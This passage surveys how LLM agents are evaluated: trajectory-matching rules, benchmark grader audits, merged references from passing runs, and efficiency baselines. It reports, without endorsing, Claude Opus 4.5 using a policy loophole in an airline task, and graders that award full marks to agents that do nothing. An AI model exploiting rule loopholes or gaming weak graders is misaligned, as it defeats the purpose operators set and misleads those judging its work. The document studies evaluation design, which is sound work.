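Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, present AuditKIT, an evaluation library that pairs calls one to one. They found that three existing tools also pair calls, but greedily, giving each call the first match that is still free. This can reject a correct run. Suppose the reference contains two reads of `dates.py`, one with no other arguments and one with `lines=1-50`, and the evaluator allows extra arguments. A run makes both reads, starting with the more specific one. A greedy tool pairs that read with the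 general entry, and the remaining read then fails to match the specific entry. Recall is 1/2, although the agent made both reads. AuditKIT finds the largest possible set of pairs, so recall is 1.

#### Long runs

Exact matching becomes stricter as runs get longer. If each call has an independent 90% chance of matching the reference, a run of 4 calls matches exactly 66% of the time, and a run of 15 calls matches exactly 21% of the time.

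The choice of rule can reverse a comparison. Mazzolenis and Zhang tested customer-service agents on a hospital payment workflow with 19 tools and 50 simulated customers. One version of the agent received the full instructions, while another received them without the branches that didn't apply to the customer. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the shorter instructions raised the share of exact matches from 18% to 56% but lowered the LCS score from 96.7% to 91.7% and the F1 score from 97.8% to 94.2%.

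With the shorter instructions, more runs followed the workflow exactly, but the rest deviated from it more. Among runs that didn't match exactly, the agent missed or misordered an average of about 4% of the reference calls with the full instructions and 19% with the shorter ones. A developer would therefore prefer the shorter instructions when looking only at exact matches, but the full ones when looking only at F1.

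### Right answers by the wrong path

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores both the path and the final answer on the same tasks. It has 5,670 requests and uses 1,228 working tools from ten fields, such as travel, finance and music. The reference paths have from three to more than ten calls. In parallel tasks the calls are independent, so the reference is an unordered set. In sequential tasks each step uses the output of an earlier one.

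He and colleagues wrote the path first and the request afterwards. Each parallel path has two requests, a simple one that spells out what the user needs and a hard one that only implies it. For example, the simple request may ask for hotels sorted by review score, and the hard one for hotels "with good record". They also removed tools that did the same job as another, so that each step would have one clearly right tool. Path matching should therefore be fairer on these tasks than on most.

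Their exact match compares only tool names. A language model judges whether the final answer agrees with the reference answer. The table shows five of the ten models they tested, all from 2025.

| Model | Simple parallel: path / answer | Hard parallel: path / answer | Sequential: path / answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 84.6% / 90.5% | 44.5% / 51.7% | 81.9% / 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.3% / 88.9% | 43.9% / 45.8% | 82.5% / 82.3% |
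| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% / 83.4% | 15.5% / 38.0% | 69.3% / 67.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65.2% / 72.6% | 17.4% / 38.7% | 53.8% / 65.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.4% / 89.8% | 44.0% / 47.9% | 82.4% / 79.1% |

The gap is widest for GPT-5 mini on hard requests, where it answered 38.0% correctly but matched the reference path on only 15.5%. So at least 22.5% of its runs on these requests, or about three fifths of the correct ones, reached the right answer without matching the path. An evaluator that accepted only exact matches would reject all of these runs.

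A run can also match the expected path and still give a wrong answer. On sequential tasks, Qwen3-235B matched the path in 82.4% of runs but answered correctly in only 79.1%, so at least 3.3% of its runs made the expected calls and got the answer wrong. Comparing only tool names can't detect when an agent calls the right tool with the wrong arguments. Both kinds of disagreement between path and answer may be more common than the averages show, because they partly cancel out.

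Answers could be marked correct without a matching path for several reasons. An agent may make a harmless extra call. For example, one model fetched every airport code to answer a question about Zurich. An agent may also skip a lookup in the reference path because it already has the fact. The hard requests contain less information than the simple ones but have the same reference path, so that path can be too strict, like a test that requires a name the task never states. The judge may also have accepted some wrong answers.

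The two scores can also move in opposite directions. He and colleagues report that ReAct, a method in which the model reasons about each result before making its next call, consistently improved tool use. With Claude 4 on hard requests, it raised exact matches from 44.5% to 46.3% but lowered correct answers from 51.7% to 41.8%.

### References with several routes

An evaluator who knows several good paths can list them all. In AuditKIT, a reference can include alternatives under the label `any_of`. For the leap-year task, a second path could be to search, read, edit, and compare the result with Python's calendar library. The unusual but correct run would then pass an in-order match, which it fails against the original path.

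AuditKIT compares the run with every route, selects the one with the highest F1 score and uses it for all the other measures. Otherwise, a report might combine the precision from one route with the recall from another, and the two figures wouldn't describe the same comparison. Because AuditKIT selects the best-scoring route after the run, adding routes can only raise the F1 score or leave it unchanged. Arora and colleagues therefore call these scores optimistic and don't treat them as independent evidence of success.

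They also record which calls the agent made together. If two lookups are independent, an agent can save time by making both at once. If one depends on the other's output, making both at once is an error. Two runs can have the same F1 score and differ only in this respect. But an agent that makes independent calls one after another may still do the task correctly, even if its timing doesn't match the reference.

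A list of routes can't include one that nobody has thought of. Evaluators can partly avoid this problem by building references from many successful runs, or by requiring only a few necessary steps. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the second approach in *DynSTEER*, using a graph of milestones shared by most of a set of machine-written plans.

### Rules against particular steps

A developer can also specify what an agent must not do. In *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026), each test case can forbid certain tools or arguments and limit a tool to one use. It can also give an expected sequence of calls, which the program checks for either an exact match or a looser in-order match. If the developer leaves the sequence empty, the prohibitions still apply, so the developer can rule out a dangerous step without prescribing a path.

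In one case, a user asks for the details of product SKU-42. The agent searches the catalogue for "wireless mouse", retrieves the product and describes it correctly. The expected path contains only the retrieval, so the strict rule rejects the run, while the relaxed rule would accept it. Gupta leaves the choice of rule to whoever is responsible for the workflow, because a correct answer doesn't show whether the extra search was acceptable. The search would be harmless in most shops, so the case is a better example of an overly strict path than of a dangerous shortcut.

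Another of Gupta's examples is a stronger reason to check the calls. An agent is allowed to look up support tickets but must not set the argument `includePrivateNotes`, which would return notes it has no permission to read. Setting it doesn't change the database, and the notes may never appear in the agent's answer, so a check of the result could miss the violation.

Gupta's program gave the right verdict on all 55 test cases, but these results don't measure its error rate on real agents. The cases are synthetic, with 30 faults that each break exactly one of three groups of rules, and the tests used no live model.

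### Comparing end states

The grader for τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, can check whether the final database matches the one the reference actions produce, whether the run includes the expected tool calls, and whether the agent's messages contain the required information. Each task specifies which of these checks count.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues, who built Veritas, audited the graders of 146 airline and banking tasks. For each task, they tested the grader on near misses, equivalent runs with a harmless extra step such as a lookup, and a run that does nothing.

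| What the grader does | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rejects inaction and every near miss | 89 |
| Rejects inaction but accepts at least one near miss | 33 |
| Accepts inaction on the database comparison | 24 |

On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the graders catch an average of 53% of the near misses, so an agent that skips one required step or gets one value slightly wrong has nearly an even chance of passing. The database comparison can't detect a missing lookup, because a lookup changes no records. Skipping the lookup is an error only if the agent was required to do it.

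The 24 tasks that accept inaction all come from the airline part. Their reference actions don't change the database, which would be right if the airline's policy forbids what the customer wants. An agent that does nothing therefore leaves the database in the same state as one that checks the policy and explains the refusal. The grader doesn't count expected calls on these tasks either, and on 23 of them it doesn't check the messages for any information. Doing nothing earns full marks on those 23, so an agent that never acts would score about 16% across the 146 tasks. Zhu and colleagues had found the same weakness in the original τ-bench.

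None of the graders rejected an equivalent run. But an extra lookup doesn't change the database, so the audit confirms only that the graders accept different routes to the expected state. It doesn't show that they accept every state that would satisfy the task.

#### The loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found

In the flight-booking task it failed, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a state that didn't match the grader's expected state. The airline's policy doesn't let an agent change the flights on a basic economy ticket, but it does let the agent upgrade the ticket to a higher cabin, where flight changes are allowed. One loophole the model found was to upgrade the ticket, with the customer paying the difference, and then change the flights. It could then return the customer to a cheaper cabin.

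Anthropic calls the result better for the user in its guide to evaluations, but classifies the behaviour as "policy loophole discovery" in its list of the model's capabilities.

Both descriptions fit. Each step followed the written policy, but together the steps gave the customer something the basic economy rule was meant to prevent. Failing the run is a wrong reject if the task is to help the customer within the written rules, but the airline could reasonably call the run a failure if the agent should also uphold the purpose of those rules. Grading against the expected end state applies the second reading, though the agent isn't told this.

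Comparing end states allows any route to the expected state but still rejects an acceptable state that nobody listed. That was the grader's problem in this case, though people sometimes use the case to argue against checking an agent's path. The benchmark's maintainers first have to decide whether they want to allow the changed booking. They could then either add it as a second correct outcome or state in the policy that an upgrade doesn't make a basic economy ticket changeable.

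### When the procedure is part of the task

Anthropic's advice to grade results where possible is most convincing for tasks like fixing a bug, where the user cares about the final code and it does no harm if the agent reads files in an unusual order. TRAJECT-Bench's results support this advice for answering questions too, since exact matching would reject most of GPT-5 mini's correct answers to hard requests. Ouajdi and colleagues report path agreement separately from answer quality because several paths may solve one task.

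Other developers check the path deliberately. The documentation for ADK, Google's kit for building agents, recommends comparing tool calls if a workflow requires specific calls in a specific order. LangChain, which also provides tools for building agents, recommends a fixed reference path for well-defined workflows where the developer knows which calls to expect.

Their case is strongest where a rule concerns the steps themselves. Suppose a bank requires its agent to verify a customer's identity before discussing an account. An agent that skips the check may happen to be talking to the right person, give correct information and leave every balance as it should be. Judging by the result would reward the agent for being lucky, even though it broke the rule and the next caller may be an impostor.

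#### Required steps that leave a record

The end state sometimes shows whether the agent followed the procedure. In one τ²-bench banking task, a customer asks whether she has spent enough to get her card's annual fee back. The agent has to verify her identity, and a tool records the verification in the database. Zhang, Bai and colleagues took a successful run and removed only the call to this tool and its result. The customer still gives her date of birth and address in the conversation, but the official grader rejects the altered run because the record is missing.

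A grader written by an ordinary coding agent accepted the same run. It looked for either a verification record or a conversation in which the agent asked for identity details and the customer supplied them. But asking for a date of birth doesn't verify it, so the database is better evidence here.

Developers can check much of a procedure through the end state if their systems record each required step. But a record without a timestamp can't show whether the agent verified the customer before or after discussing the account, and a forbidden lookup may leave no record.

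#### Checking only the steps that matter

Anthropic doesn't rule out checks on tool calls. Its sample grader for a refund requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to 100 or less and send a confirmation. Its sample for a coding task requires the agent to read a file, edit a file and run the tests.

The refund list is easier to defend than the coding list, since a company may have good reasons to insist on an identity check whatever else the agent does. The coding list could reject the unusual leap-year run, in which the agent replaced the project's tests with a better check of its own. Anthropic offers this list to illustrate the available graders and says that coding evaluations typically need only tests and a review of code quality.

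Even there, the matching rule matters. An any-order match accepts an agent that pays the refund and verifies the customer afterwards. An in-order match with the two-step reference "verify, refund" rejects that run but accepts "refund, verify, refund", because the required sequence appears at the end. The evaluator can reject this run too by forbidding a second refund, and Gupta's rules can express both conditions. Neither condition restricts how the agent conducts the rest of the conversation, so an unforeseen but harmless approach still passes.

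If evaluators required a full reference path, they would reject many such approaches without making the refund any safer. A full path suits a workflow that leaves the agent no choice, such as a fixed series of regulatory checks. For bug fixes and research questions, evaluators can usually judge the result alone. For payments, approvals and access to private records, they need to check both the result and the few steps that the rules require or forbid.

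Exact paths are also useful when there is more than one right way to do a task. ADK's documentation recommends them for regression testing, in which developers rerun old cases after an update to see whether the agent's behaviour has changed. Developers can then read the runs that don't match and decide whether the new behaviour is worse.

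## Building a reference from several passing runs

Benchmarks produce many successful runs, which can include approaches that nobody thought to list by hand. AgentLens, which Sahoo and colleagues published in May 2026, merges several passing runs on a task into one reference and scores other runs by how closely they follow it. This makes the reference depend less on one agent's habits, but the hidden tests still determine which runs count as passing and can be used to build it.

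### Merging two runs

Here are two correct runs on the leap-year task from the first section, cut down to their main steps:

- search for the function, open its file, edit the condition, run the date tests;
- search for the function, open its file, run a comparison script, replace the function's body, rerun the script.

A prefix tree acceptor stores both runs in one structure. The first run becomes a chain with one node per step. To add the second run, the program follows the chain from the beginning for as long as the steps match. The first two steps, searching and opening the file, are the same in both runs, but the third is different, so the program starts a new branch there.

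```
search — open —+— edit condition — run date tests
               |
               +— run script — replace body — rerun script
```

The tree accepts a run if its steps follow a path from the start to the end of a branch. So far it accepts only the two runs it was built from, so it is just a compact way to store them.

The graph accepts more runs once the program also merges matching steps further along. "Edit condition" and "replace body" both change `is_leap_year`. If the program treats them as the same action, the branches meet at the edit and separate again afterwards. The graph then accepts a run that compares the function with the calendar library, edits it and runs the date tests. Neither agent did this, but it is a sensible approach. The graph also accepts a run that searches, opens the file, edits it and reruns a script it never wrote.

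Sahoo and colleagues keep the name "prefix tree acceptor" for their merged reference but describe it as a directed acyclic graph, in which branches can rejoin. They say that each path through it is a known good solution, but that is certain only if the branches never rejoin.

### When two steps count as the same

AgentLens first uses fixed rules, without a language model, to assign each step to one of four stages: exploration, implementation, verification, or orchestration, which covers bookkeeping and reasoning. Searching and listing files always count as exploration, and running tests counts as verification. Reading a file usually counts as exploration, but it counts as verification if the agent has already edited that file. Labelling steps by tool name alone would put 70–80% of them in one stage, since most are terminal commands.

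Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 steps to check these rules. They reached a consensus on 192, and AgentLens gave the same label for 93.8% of those. Most of its errors were exploratory steps that it labelled as verification. (The paper's text describes the opposite error, but its table implies that AgentLens found 63 verification steps where the annotators found 55.)

Next, AgentLens decides which steps in different runs are the same action. It tries four rules in order:

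1. The steps have identical content.
2. They target the same function, class or module.
3. They read or edit line ranges in the same file that overlap by at least 30%.
4. They are terminal commands of the same kind, such as searches, and more than half of their distinct words are the same.

Under the fourth rule, `grep -n is_leap_year dates.py` matches `rg -n is_leap_year dates.py` because the commands share three of their five distinct words. When Sahoo and colleagues varied the thresholds in the last two rules, neither the ranking of the models nor the share of runs with low scores changed.

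The second rule has a larger effect on what the reference can detect because it compares edits only by location. The correct leap-year edit and the edit that gets the year 2000 wrong both change `is_leap_year`, so AgentLens treats them as the same action.

### From the graph to a score

Sahoo and colleagues collected 2,614 runs of the OpenHands agent on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using eight models released between 2024 and early 2026. They built references only for the 47 tasks with at least five passing runs. Those tasks had 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed. They never scored a run against a reference that included it.

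AgentLens calculates four signals for each run:

- **Structural alignment** is the harmonic mean of recall and precision against the best-matching path, counting recall in order and precision in any order.
- **Set coverage** is the share of all the graph's steps that the run matches, in any order.
- **Coherence** measures whether the run moves forward through the stages.
- **Temporal profile** divides the run into thirds and compares the mix of stages in each third with the mix in the reference.

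The formula for coherence is

(F / (F + B)) × (1 − r / T)

F is the number of forward moves, such as from exploration to implementation, and includes moves into orchestration. B is the number of backward moves, such as from verification to exploration. T is the total number of transitions between steps, including those within a stage, and r is the number of blind retries, in which the agent repeats an action without learning anything. With six forward moves, two backward moves and four retries among twelve transitions, coherence is 6/8 × 8/12 = 0.5.

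The four signals form a score called f, with weights of 0.20, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.35 in the order above. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights that best separated passing from failing runs among 278 other runs.

AgentLens sorts passing runs into tiers using a different score, q. This score leaves out the temporal profile, which has the largest weight in f, and replaces set coverage with coverage of the best-matching path. It adds stage completeness, the share of the reference's stages that the run matches at least once, and workflow similarity, which compares the order of stages using the longest common subsequence. It also gives every passing run 10 points for its outcome.

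A passing run is Ideal if its q is 70 or more, Solid if it is from 47 up to 70, and a Lucky Pass if it is below 47. The cutoff of 70 is a convention. The cutoff of 47 comes from a different score, f. In the 278 runs, an f of 46.4 best separated passes from failures by their process, and Sahoo and colleagues rounded this up and applied it to q. Nobody checked whether the cutoff also separates good passes from bad ones, and the annotators judged only single steps.

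#### A constructed example

Suppose a correct run takes an unusual route and matches little of the reference. The table shows its score with two values for coherence.

| Component | Weight | Value (out of 100) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the best-matching path | 0.25 | 15 | 3.75 |
| Stage completeness | 0.18 | 50 | 9.00 |
| Workflow similarity | 0.12 | 40 | 4.80 |
| Structural alignment | 0.10 | 20 | 2.00 |
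| Outcome | 0.10 | 100 | 10.00 |
| Coherence | 0.25 | 100 or 60 | 25.00 or 15.00 |
| **q** | | | **54.55 or 44.55** |

With a coherence of 1.0 the run is Solid, and with 0.6 it is a Lucky Pass. The boundary lies at about 0.70.

An agent can lose that much coherence without doing anything wrong. Suppose the fix involves three files. One agent prints all three with `cat` and then edits them. It moves forward once and never back, so its coherence is 1.0. Another prints and edits one file at a time. It makes three forward moves and two backward ones, so its coherence is 3/5, or 0.6. If the other components are the same, AgentLens labels the first run Solid and the second a Lucky Pass, although both agents read the same files and made the same edits. Neither agent ran a test, but skipping tests doesn't affect coherence.

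No unusual run with these values can be Ideal, since even perfect coherence leaves it 15 points short.

### Most passing runs don't resemble the reference

About 53% of the passing runs were coherent but structurally unlike the reference, with structural alignment between 0.30 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only about 18% had both high alignment and high coherence. An evaluator who looked at alignment alone would mark down more than half of the successful runs for taking a different route. AgentLens mostly avoids this because q gives alignment little weight. The coherent but structurally different runs typically scored between 55 and 72.

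Some sound runs still fall below the cutoff. On a Sphinx task, an agent using GPT-5.2-Codex took 14 steps to reproduce the bug, fix it and check the fix. AgentLens classified the run as a Lucky Pass because it covered only 11.3% of the reference. Sahoo and colleagues attribute 15 of their 122 Lucky Passes to valid strategies missing from the reference.

Merging runs also separated passes from failures less well than a simpler method, which compares each run with individual passing runs and keeps the best match. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing run scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, so guessing gives 0.5. AgentLens reached 0.766 with f, and the simpler method reached 0.805. The simpler method may have had more passing runs to choose from, so the gap doesn't prove that merging itself loses information.

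Sahoo and colleagues prefer the graph because it shows where a run departs from every known route. In one Astropy task, the passing runs split into two groups at the eighth step, and another run edited a file that neither group had touched. Comparing a run with only its best match could also find the first difference, but it couldn't show whether another passing run had made the same choice. The graph therefore has an advantage for diagnosis, although the evidence favours using the individual runs to predict whether a run passed.

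### The choice of runs changes the result

On the set of 278 runs, Sahoo and colleagues built references from two to seven passing runs. They drew runs at random up to three times per task, for 41 attempts in all. Some of the resulting graphs were too large to score.

| Runs merged | Mean AUROC | Attempts scored |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.749 | 41 of 41 |
| 3 | 0.697 | 40 of 41 |
| 4 | 0.670 | 36 of 41 |
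| 5 | 0.777 | 31 of 41 |
| 6 | 0.863 | 13 of 41 |
| 7 | 0.822 | 10 of 41 |

They dismiss the high values for six and seven runs as survivorship bias, since only the tasks that were easier to score remained. The same may be partly true of five, the number they chose, because a quarter of the attempts had already dropped out. Scores also varied widely between attempts, with standard deviations from 0.13 to 0.29, so the table is a weak basis for preferring one number of runs over another.

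In a closer test on one Astropy task, the researchers drew ten different sets of four passing runs and merged each set in six different orders. Across these 60 scorings, the choice of runs explained 64.1% of the variation in AUROC, and the order of merging explained the other 35.9%. For seven of the ten sets, the order made no difference. The average AUROC for a set ranged from 0.667 to 1.0, so the choice of runs could make the same method look mediocre or perfect on this task. Because the test covered only one task, it can't show how typical this is.

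A model might also benefit if the reference includes its own other runs, since they probably share its habits. When Sahoo and colleagues excluded all of a model's runs from the references used to score it, average scores fell for seven of the eight models, by up to 3.8 points. Only the top three models changed rank.

These later tests used references that had all been rebuilt from newly drawn sets of five runs. The share of passing runs classified as Lucky Passes was 10.7% in the main results but 8.3% with the rebuilt references, even though the runs being scored were the same. The 10.7% therefore depends partly on which passing runs happened to be in the references.

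The requirement of five passing runs also excludes hard tasks that agents rarely solve. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gets around a shortage of passing runs by giving the agent the correct answer and asking it to work through the task anyway. A second agent rejects runs that repeat the answer without using the necessary tools. *HarnessEvolve* uses the remaining runs to find the first step where a failed run went wrong. These runs are a poor standard for judging wasted steps, because an agent that starts without the answer may need to explore more.

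### Wrong runs inside the reference

The passing runs in a reference can include wrong ones. SWE-ABS estimated that about one in five accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. If errors were independent, five passing runs would all be correct about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so about 67% of references built from five runs would contain at least one wrong run. The table repeats the calculation for two lower estimates from the section on weak tests.

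| Share of passing runs that are wrong | 2 runs merged | 5 runs merged | 10 runs merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6% | 15% | 33% | 55% |
| 11% | 21% | 44% | 69% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

Merging more runs covers more valid routes, but it also makes a wrong run more likely.

Errors are not independent, though. All agents on a task face the same tests, so when those tests miss a requirement, several agents may pass with the same omission. Suppose that all the errors fall in half of the tasks, roughly as SWE-ABS found, and that 40% of the passing runs there are wrong. The average error rate is still 20%, but the share of references with a wrong run falls from 67% to 46%, which is half of 1 − 0.6⁵. Each reference in the affected half contains two wrong runs on average. In the extreme case, every passing run would be wrong in a fifth of the tasks and none would be wrong in the rest. Then only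 20% of references would contain wrong runs, but every run in those references would be wrong.

The harm from a wrong run depends on its path. The wrong leap-year run takes the same steps as the direct one, so merging it leaves the graph unchanged.

Merging a run that omits a required step does more damage. The hidden test for the Navidrome task doesn't check for the required database column. If one of five merged runs had skipped that column, the graph would contain a path without it. AgentLens measures coverage against the best-matching path, so any later run with the same omission could match that path completely.

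Sahoo and colleagues tested whether a related problem, Lucky Passes in the references, affected their results. In 30 of the 47 tasks, at least one passing run was a Lucky Pass that could have entered the reference. When they rebuilt the references without Lucky Passes, the share of runs classified as Lucky rose from 8.3% to 9.2%, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. But they removed runs for having low process scores, so the wrong leap-year run, which is short and orderly, would stay in. Although they acknowledge that even a high-scoring run may contain an incorrect patch, they did not test the effect of removing wrong patches. They could do this by dropping the runs whose patches fail strengthened tests, which already exist for SWE-bench Verified.

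### Keeping only the steps that every run shares

AgentLens scores a run against everything in the graph. In *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026) reduce the graph to the steps that every successful run included. Two of them also worked on AgentLens, which builds on this method.

Their program merges 2 to 10 passing runs and looks for dominators, a concept from compiler design. One state dominates another if every path from the start to the second state goes through the first. The program works backwards from the successful end states and keeps only the states that dominate them. A new run passes if it goes through these states in order and finishes in the right one. If the two leap-year runs at the start of this section meet at the edit, they share three steps: searching, opening the file and editing the function. The date tests and the comparison script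 both become optional, so a new run can check the work either way, or not at all, and still pass.

Sharma and colleagues developed the method for agents that operate a computer through its screen, so each state is a screenshot. They use simple image measures to check whether two screenshots show the same state, and a language model for the unclear cases. In their main example, an agent opens a code editor and searches for some text. A loading screen appears in only some of the passing runs, so it is optional. The editor's main window appears in all of them, so a new run that never shows it fails.

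Sharma and colleagues built a reference from three passing runs and tested it on 25 others, 11 that should pass and 14 that should fail. It classified all 25 correctly but was less reliable at explaining failures, identifying only one of three agent mistakes and eight of 11 faults in the tested product. They call this evaluation preliminary. All the product faults came from one artificial setup, in which the extension the agent was supposed to test was missing. A method that wrongly rejects 20% of correct runs would still accept all 11 about 9% of the time. Their comparison with the agent's own reports of success is hard to interpret because they give the agent's accuracy as 82.2%, which can't be a share of 25 runs.

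With only three examples, a step they share by coincidence can become a requirement. If an unnecessary step occurs in 80% of correct runs, all three examples will contain it 51% of the time, and the program will then reject every correct run without it. With ten examples, this happens 11% of the time.

Adding more examples creates the opposite risk, because one wrong run is enough to remove a requirement. If nine runs create the Navidrome column and the tenth doesn't, the column is no longer on every path, so the program treats it as optional, as it would a loading screen.

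A majority vote would resist this better. Suppose each of five passing runs has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, and every wrong run skips the same required step. Keeping only steps found in all five runs would lose that step 67% of the time, while keeping steps found in at least three would lose it only about 6% of the time. But a majority vote also makes whatever most runs did a requirement. If three of five agents ran the date tests, an agent that used a better check would fail.

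Shi and colleagues take a majority vote over plans that a language model writes from the task description before any agent starts. Their method doesn't use the hidden tests or earlier runs, so weak tests can't bring wrong runs into the reference. But if most of the plans omit the same requirement, the reference will omit it too.

### Sets of valid paths written by hand

People can also define the valid paths themselves. Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, did this for 14 simulated settings, such as a farm robot, a smart home and a bank, with about ten tasks each. For every task they supplied a manually checked automaton, which specifies what each action does in each state. An action with no defined effect in the current state counts as harmful. From the automaton they derived a finite set of "golden" paths without harmful actions or repetition.

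To score a run, they first drop the steps that leave the state unchanged, such as harmless lookups. They then count the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements, d, that would turn the run into a golden path. If the two have lengths m and n, the score is

1 − 2d / (m + n + d)

and the run gets its best score over all the golden paths. If the golden path is A, B, C and the agent does A, B, X, C, then d is 1 and the score is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

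In one task, the agent must check whether a rule is in the terms of service before enforcing it. An agent that skips the check reaches the expected final state but scores 0.5. Across the legal compliance setting, 100% of the runs reached the right final state, but the average path score was 0.41. A check like this normally changes nothing in the records, so whoever writes the automaton has to define it as a change of state. Otherwise the evaluator would drop it along with the harmless lookups.

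Having several valid paths makes efficiency harder to measure. Michelakis and colleagues divide the length of a golden path by the number of steps the agent took, using the longest golden path that is no longer than the run. If the golden paths have three and six steps, a five-step run has an efficiency of 3/5. If the agent adds one more useless step, the run is as long as the longer path and its efficiency rises to 1.

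Weak tests can't introduce errors into a reference written this way, but its completeness depends on the people who write it, and the work grows quickly. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (2025) automates part of it. People specify which tools depend on which others, and a program generates every valid order of calls. For a request to make slides about popular films, the program generates five paths through four tools. Eight independent calls would have 40,320 possible orders. *Beyond the Final Answer* evaluates agents without any reference path because annotating every valid path is expensive. A complete list isn't realistic for coding tasks, where the agent can run any command and write any text.

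### Comparing the code instead of the steps

The last approach ignores the agent's actions and follows what happens to the code. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories*, measure after each edit how far the project is from a known solution. They treat a solution as a set of changes, each consisting of a file, a line of text and whether the solution adds or removes that line. The distance to one solution is

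1 − (the number of its changes already present / the number of its changes)

and the distance of the project is its distance to the nearest known solution. It is 1 before the first edit and 0 once the agent has reproduced a complete solution.

In a Django task, one known solution has eight changes. Claude Opus 4.6 made two of them with its first edit, four by its second and all eight by its third, so its distance from that solution fell from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0. After the first edit, a different solution with six changes was closer, at 0.67, so the nearest solution can change during a run.

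Gupta and colleagues used a much larger set of solutions than AgentLens's five runs. They ran 21 models five times on each task, for 105 attempts per task, and kept the final code of every attempt that passed. At least one attempt passed on 474 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with an average of about 82 passes per task. They used the developers' fix for the other 26. On SWE-bench Pro, 169 of 731 tasks had no passing run.

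Extra edits don't increase the distance, because the formula counts only how much of a known solution the agent's changes contain. Gupta and colleagues chose it so that agents aren't penalised for adding a comment or tidying nearby code, and they rely on the hidden tests to detect any harm from the additions. An agent could therefore reproduce a complete fix, break something else and still have a distance of 0.

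The measure doesn't penalize passing solutions for being unusual. The final code of every passing run is itself a known solution, so the run ends at a distance of 0 or close to it even if no other agent wrote anything similar. For such a run, the distance mainly shows how directly the agent arrived at its own answer. When the distance rises above the lowest value reached so far, the agent has lost part of a solution it already had. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the same share of SWE-bench Verified, but Gemini's backtracking was about three times as large at its peak. Some of that backtracking was useful. In one run, Gemini deliberately undid a fix and discovered a second bug as a result.

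A failed run has no such protection. The distance is computed by comparing lines of text, so a nearly correct fix that uses different wording looks far from every solution. In the leap-year task, suppose all the known solutions replace one line with a corrected condition. An agent that replaces that line with a call to the calendar library, and then fails for an unrelated reason, has removed the right line but added a different one. Its distance is 0.5, the same as for an agent that replaces the line with a wrong condition.

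"Verified" means only that the known solutions passed the hidden tests. If 20% of passing patches are wrong, a set of 82 contains about 16 wrong ones on average, though they would again be concentrated in tasks with weak tests. Even one wrong patch can make the result misleading, because the distance is always measured to the nearest solution. An agent that reproduces a wrong but accepted patch reaches a distance of 0, just like an agent that solves the task.

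## Measuring wasted effort

A wasteful run reaches a correct result but includes steps that add neither needed information nor progress. An evaluator can count the wasted steps only by comparing the run with a baseline, the number of steps the task should take. The usual measure is an efficiency ratio, which is the baseline divided by the number of steps in the run. A run twice as long as the baseline scores 0.5.

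### Four baselines, four results

The table applies four baselines to three correct runs from the leap-year example. It assumes that a programmer would fix the function in five steps and that the evaluator accepts both the direct and the unusual route.

| Baseline | Its length | Direct run (4 steps) | Unusual run (10 steps) | Wasteful run (13 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human's steps | 5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
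| Shortest passing run | 4 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Set of accepted paths | 4 or 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Computed minimum | 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The computed minimum is 1 because an agent that already knew the file, the line and the correct rule would only have to make the edit. For the accepted paths, the table follows the rule in *CORE*, which uses the longest accepted path that is no longer than the run. This is the only baseline that shows no wasted effort in the unusual run, and only because someone had already accepted that run's route. A run shorter than every accepted path has no score under this rule.

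None of the ratios reflects correctness, so the wrong leap-year run, which also takes four steps, scores the same as the direct one.

### Human steps

*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) lists the fewest steps a person needs for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work in desktop programs. Two graduate students derived the steps, mostly from sources such as forum answers, checked each other's results and carried out every task to confirm the steps worked.

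Steps can be counted in two ways. In the first, every click or typed entry is one step. In the second, actions that a person can perform from the same view of the screen form one step, such as clicking on a field, typing and pressing Enter. Spreadsheet tasks take an average of 13.2 steps by the first count and 4.5 by the second, so the baseline depends heavily on what counts as a step.

Their Weighted Efficiency Score is

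(1/n) Σ r · (h / a) × (1 − f / S)

For each of the n tasks, r is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, h is the number of human steps, and a is the number of agent steps. The last factor penalizes long failures. In it, f is the average length of the failed runs and S is the step limit.

The best of 16 agents, Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks but scored only 15.6% with single steps and 9.6% with grouped ones. Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that even the leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. But they get these figures by dividing 41.4 by 15.6 and by 9.6, so the figures include the penalty for failed tasks. If the failed runs used half the step limit on average, the mean efficiency of the successful runs would be 0.156 / (0.5 × 0.414), or about 0.75, and the agent would have needed only about a third more steps than a person. The results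 table doesn't list the penalties, so readers can't calculate the true figure.

The penalty can also change how the agents rank. Agent S2 with Claude 3.7 solved more tasks than UI-TARS-72B-DPO (34.5% versus 23.7%) but had a lower efficiency score (6.6% versus 11.0%).

Those agents are out of date. *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several newer models have reported success rates above the human level on OSWorld-Verified. The students who set the human baseline mostly avoided scripts, which an ordinary user wouldn't write, so an agent can use less effort than the baseline. An agent that changes a whole spreadsheet with one script could score above 1.

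### Why the shortest passing run can mislead

An evaluator with several passing runs can use the shortest as a baseline without extra work. But that run may be short because the agent skipped verification.

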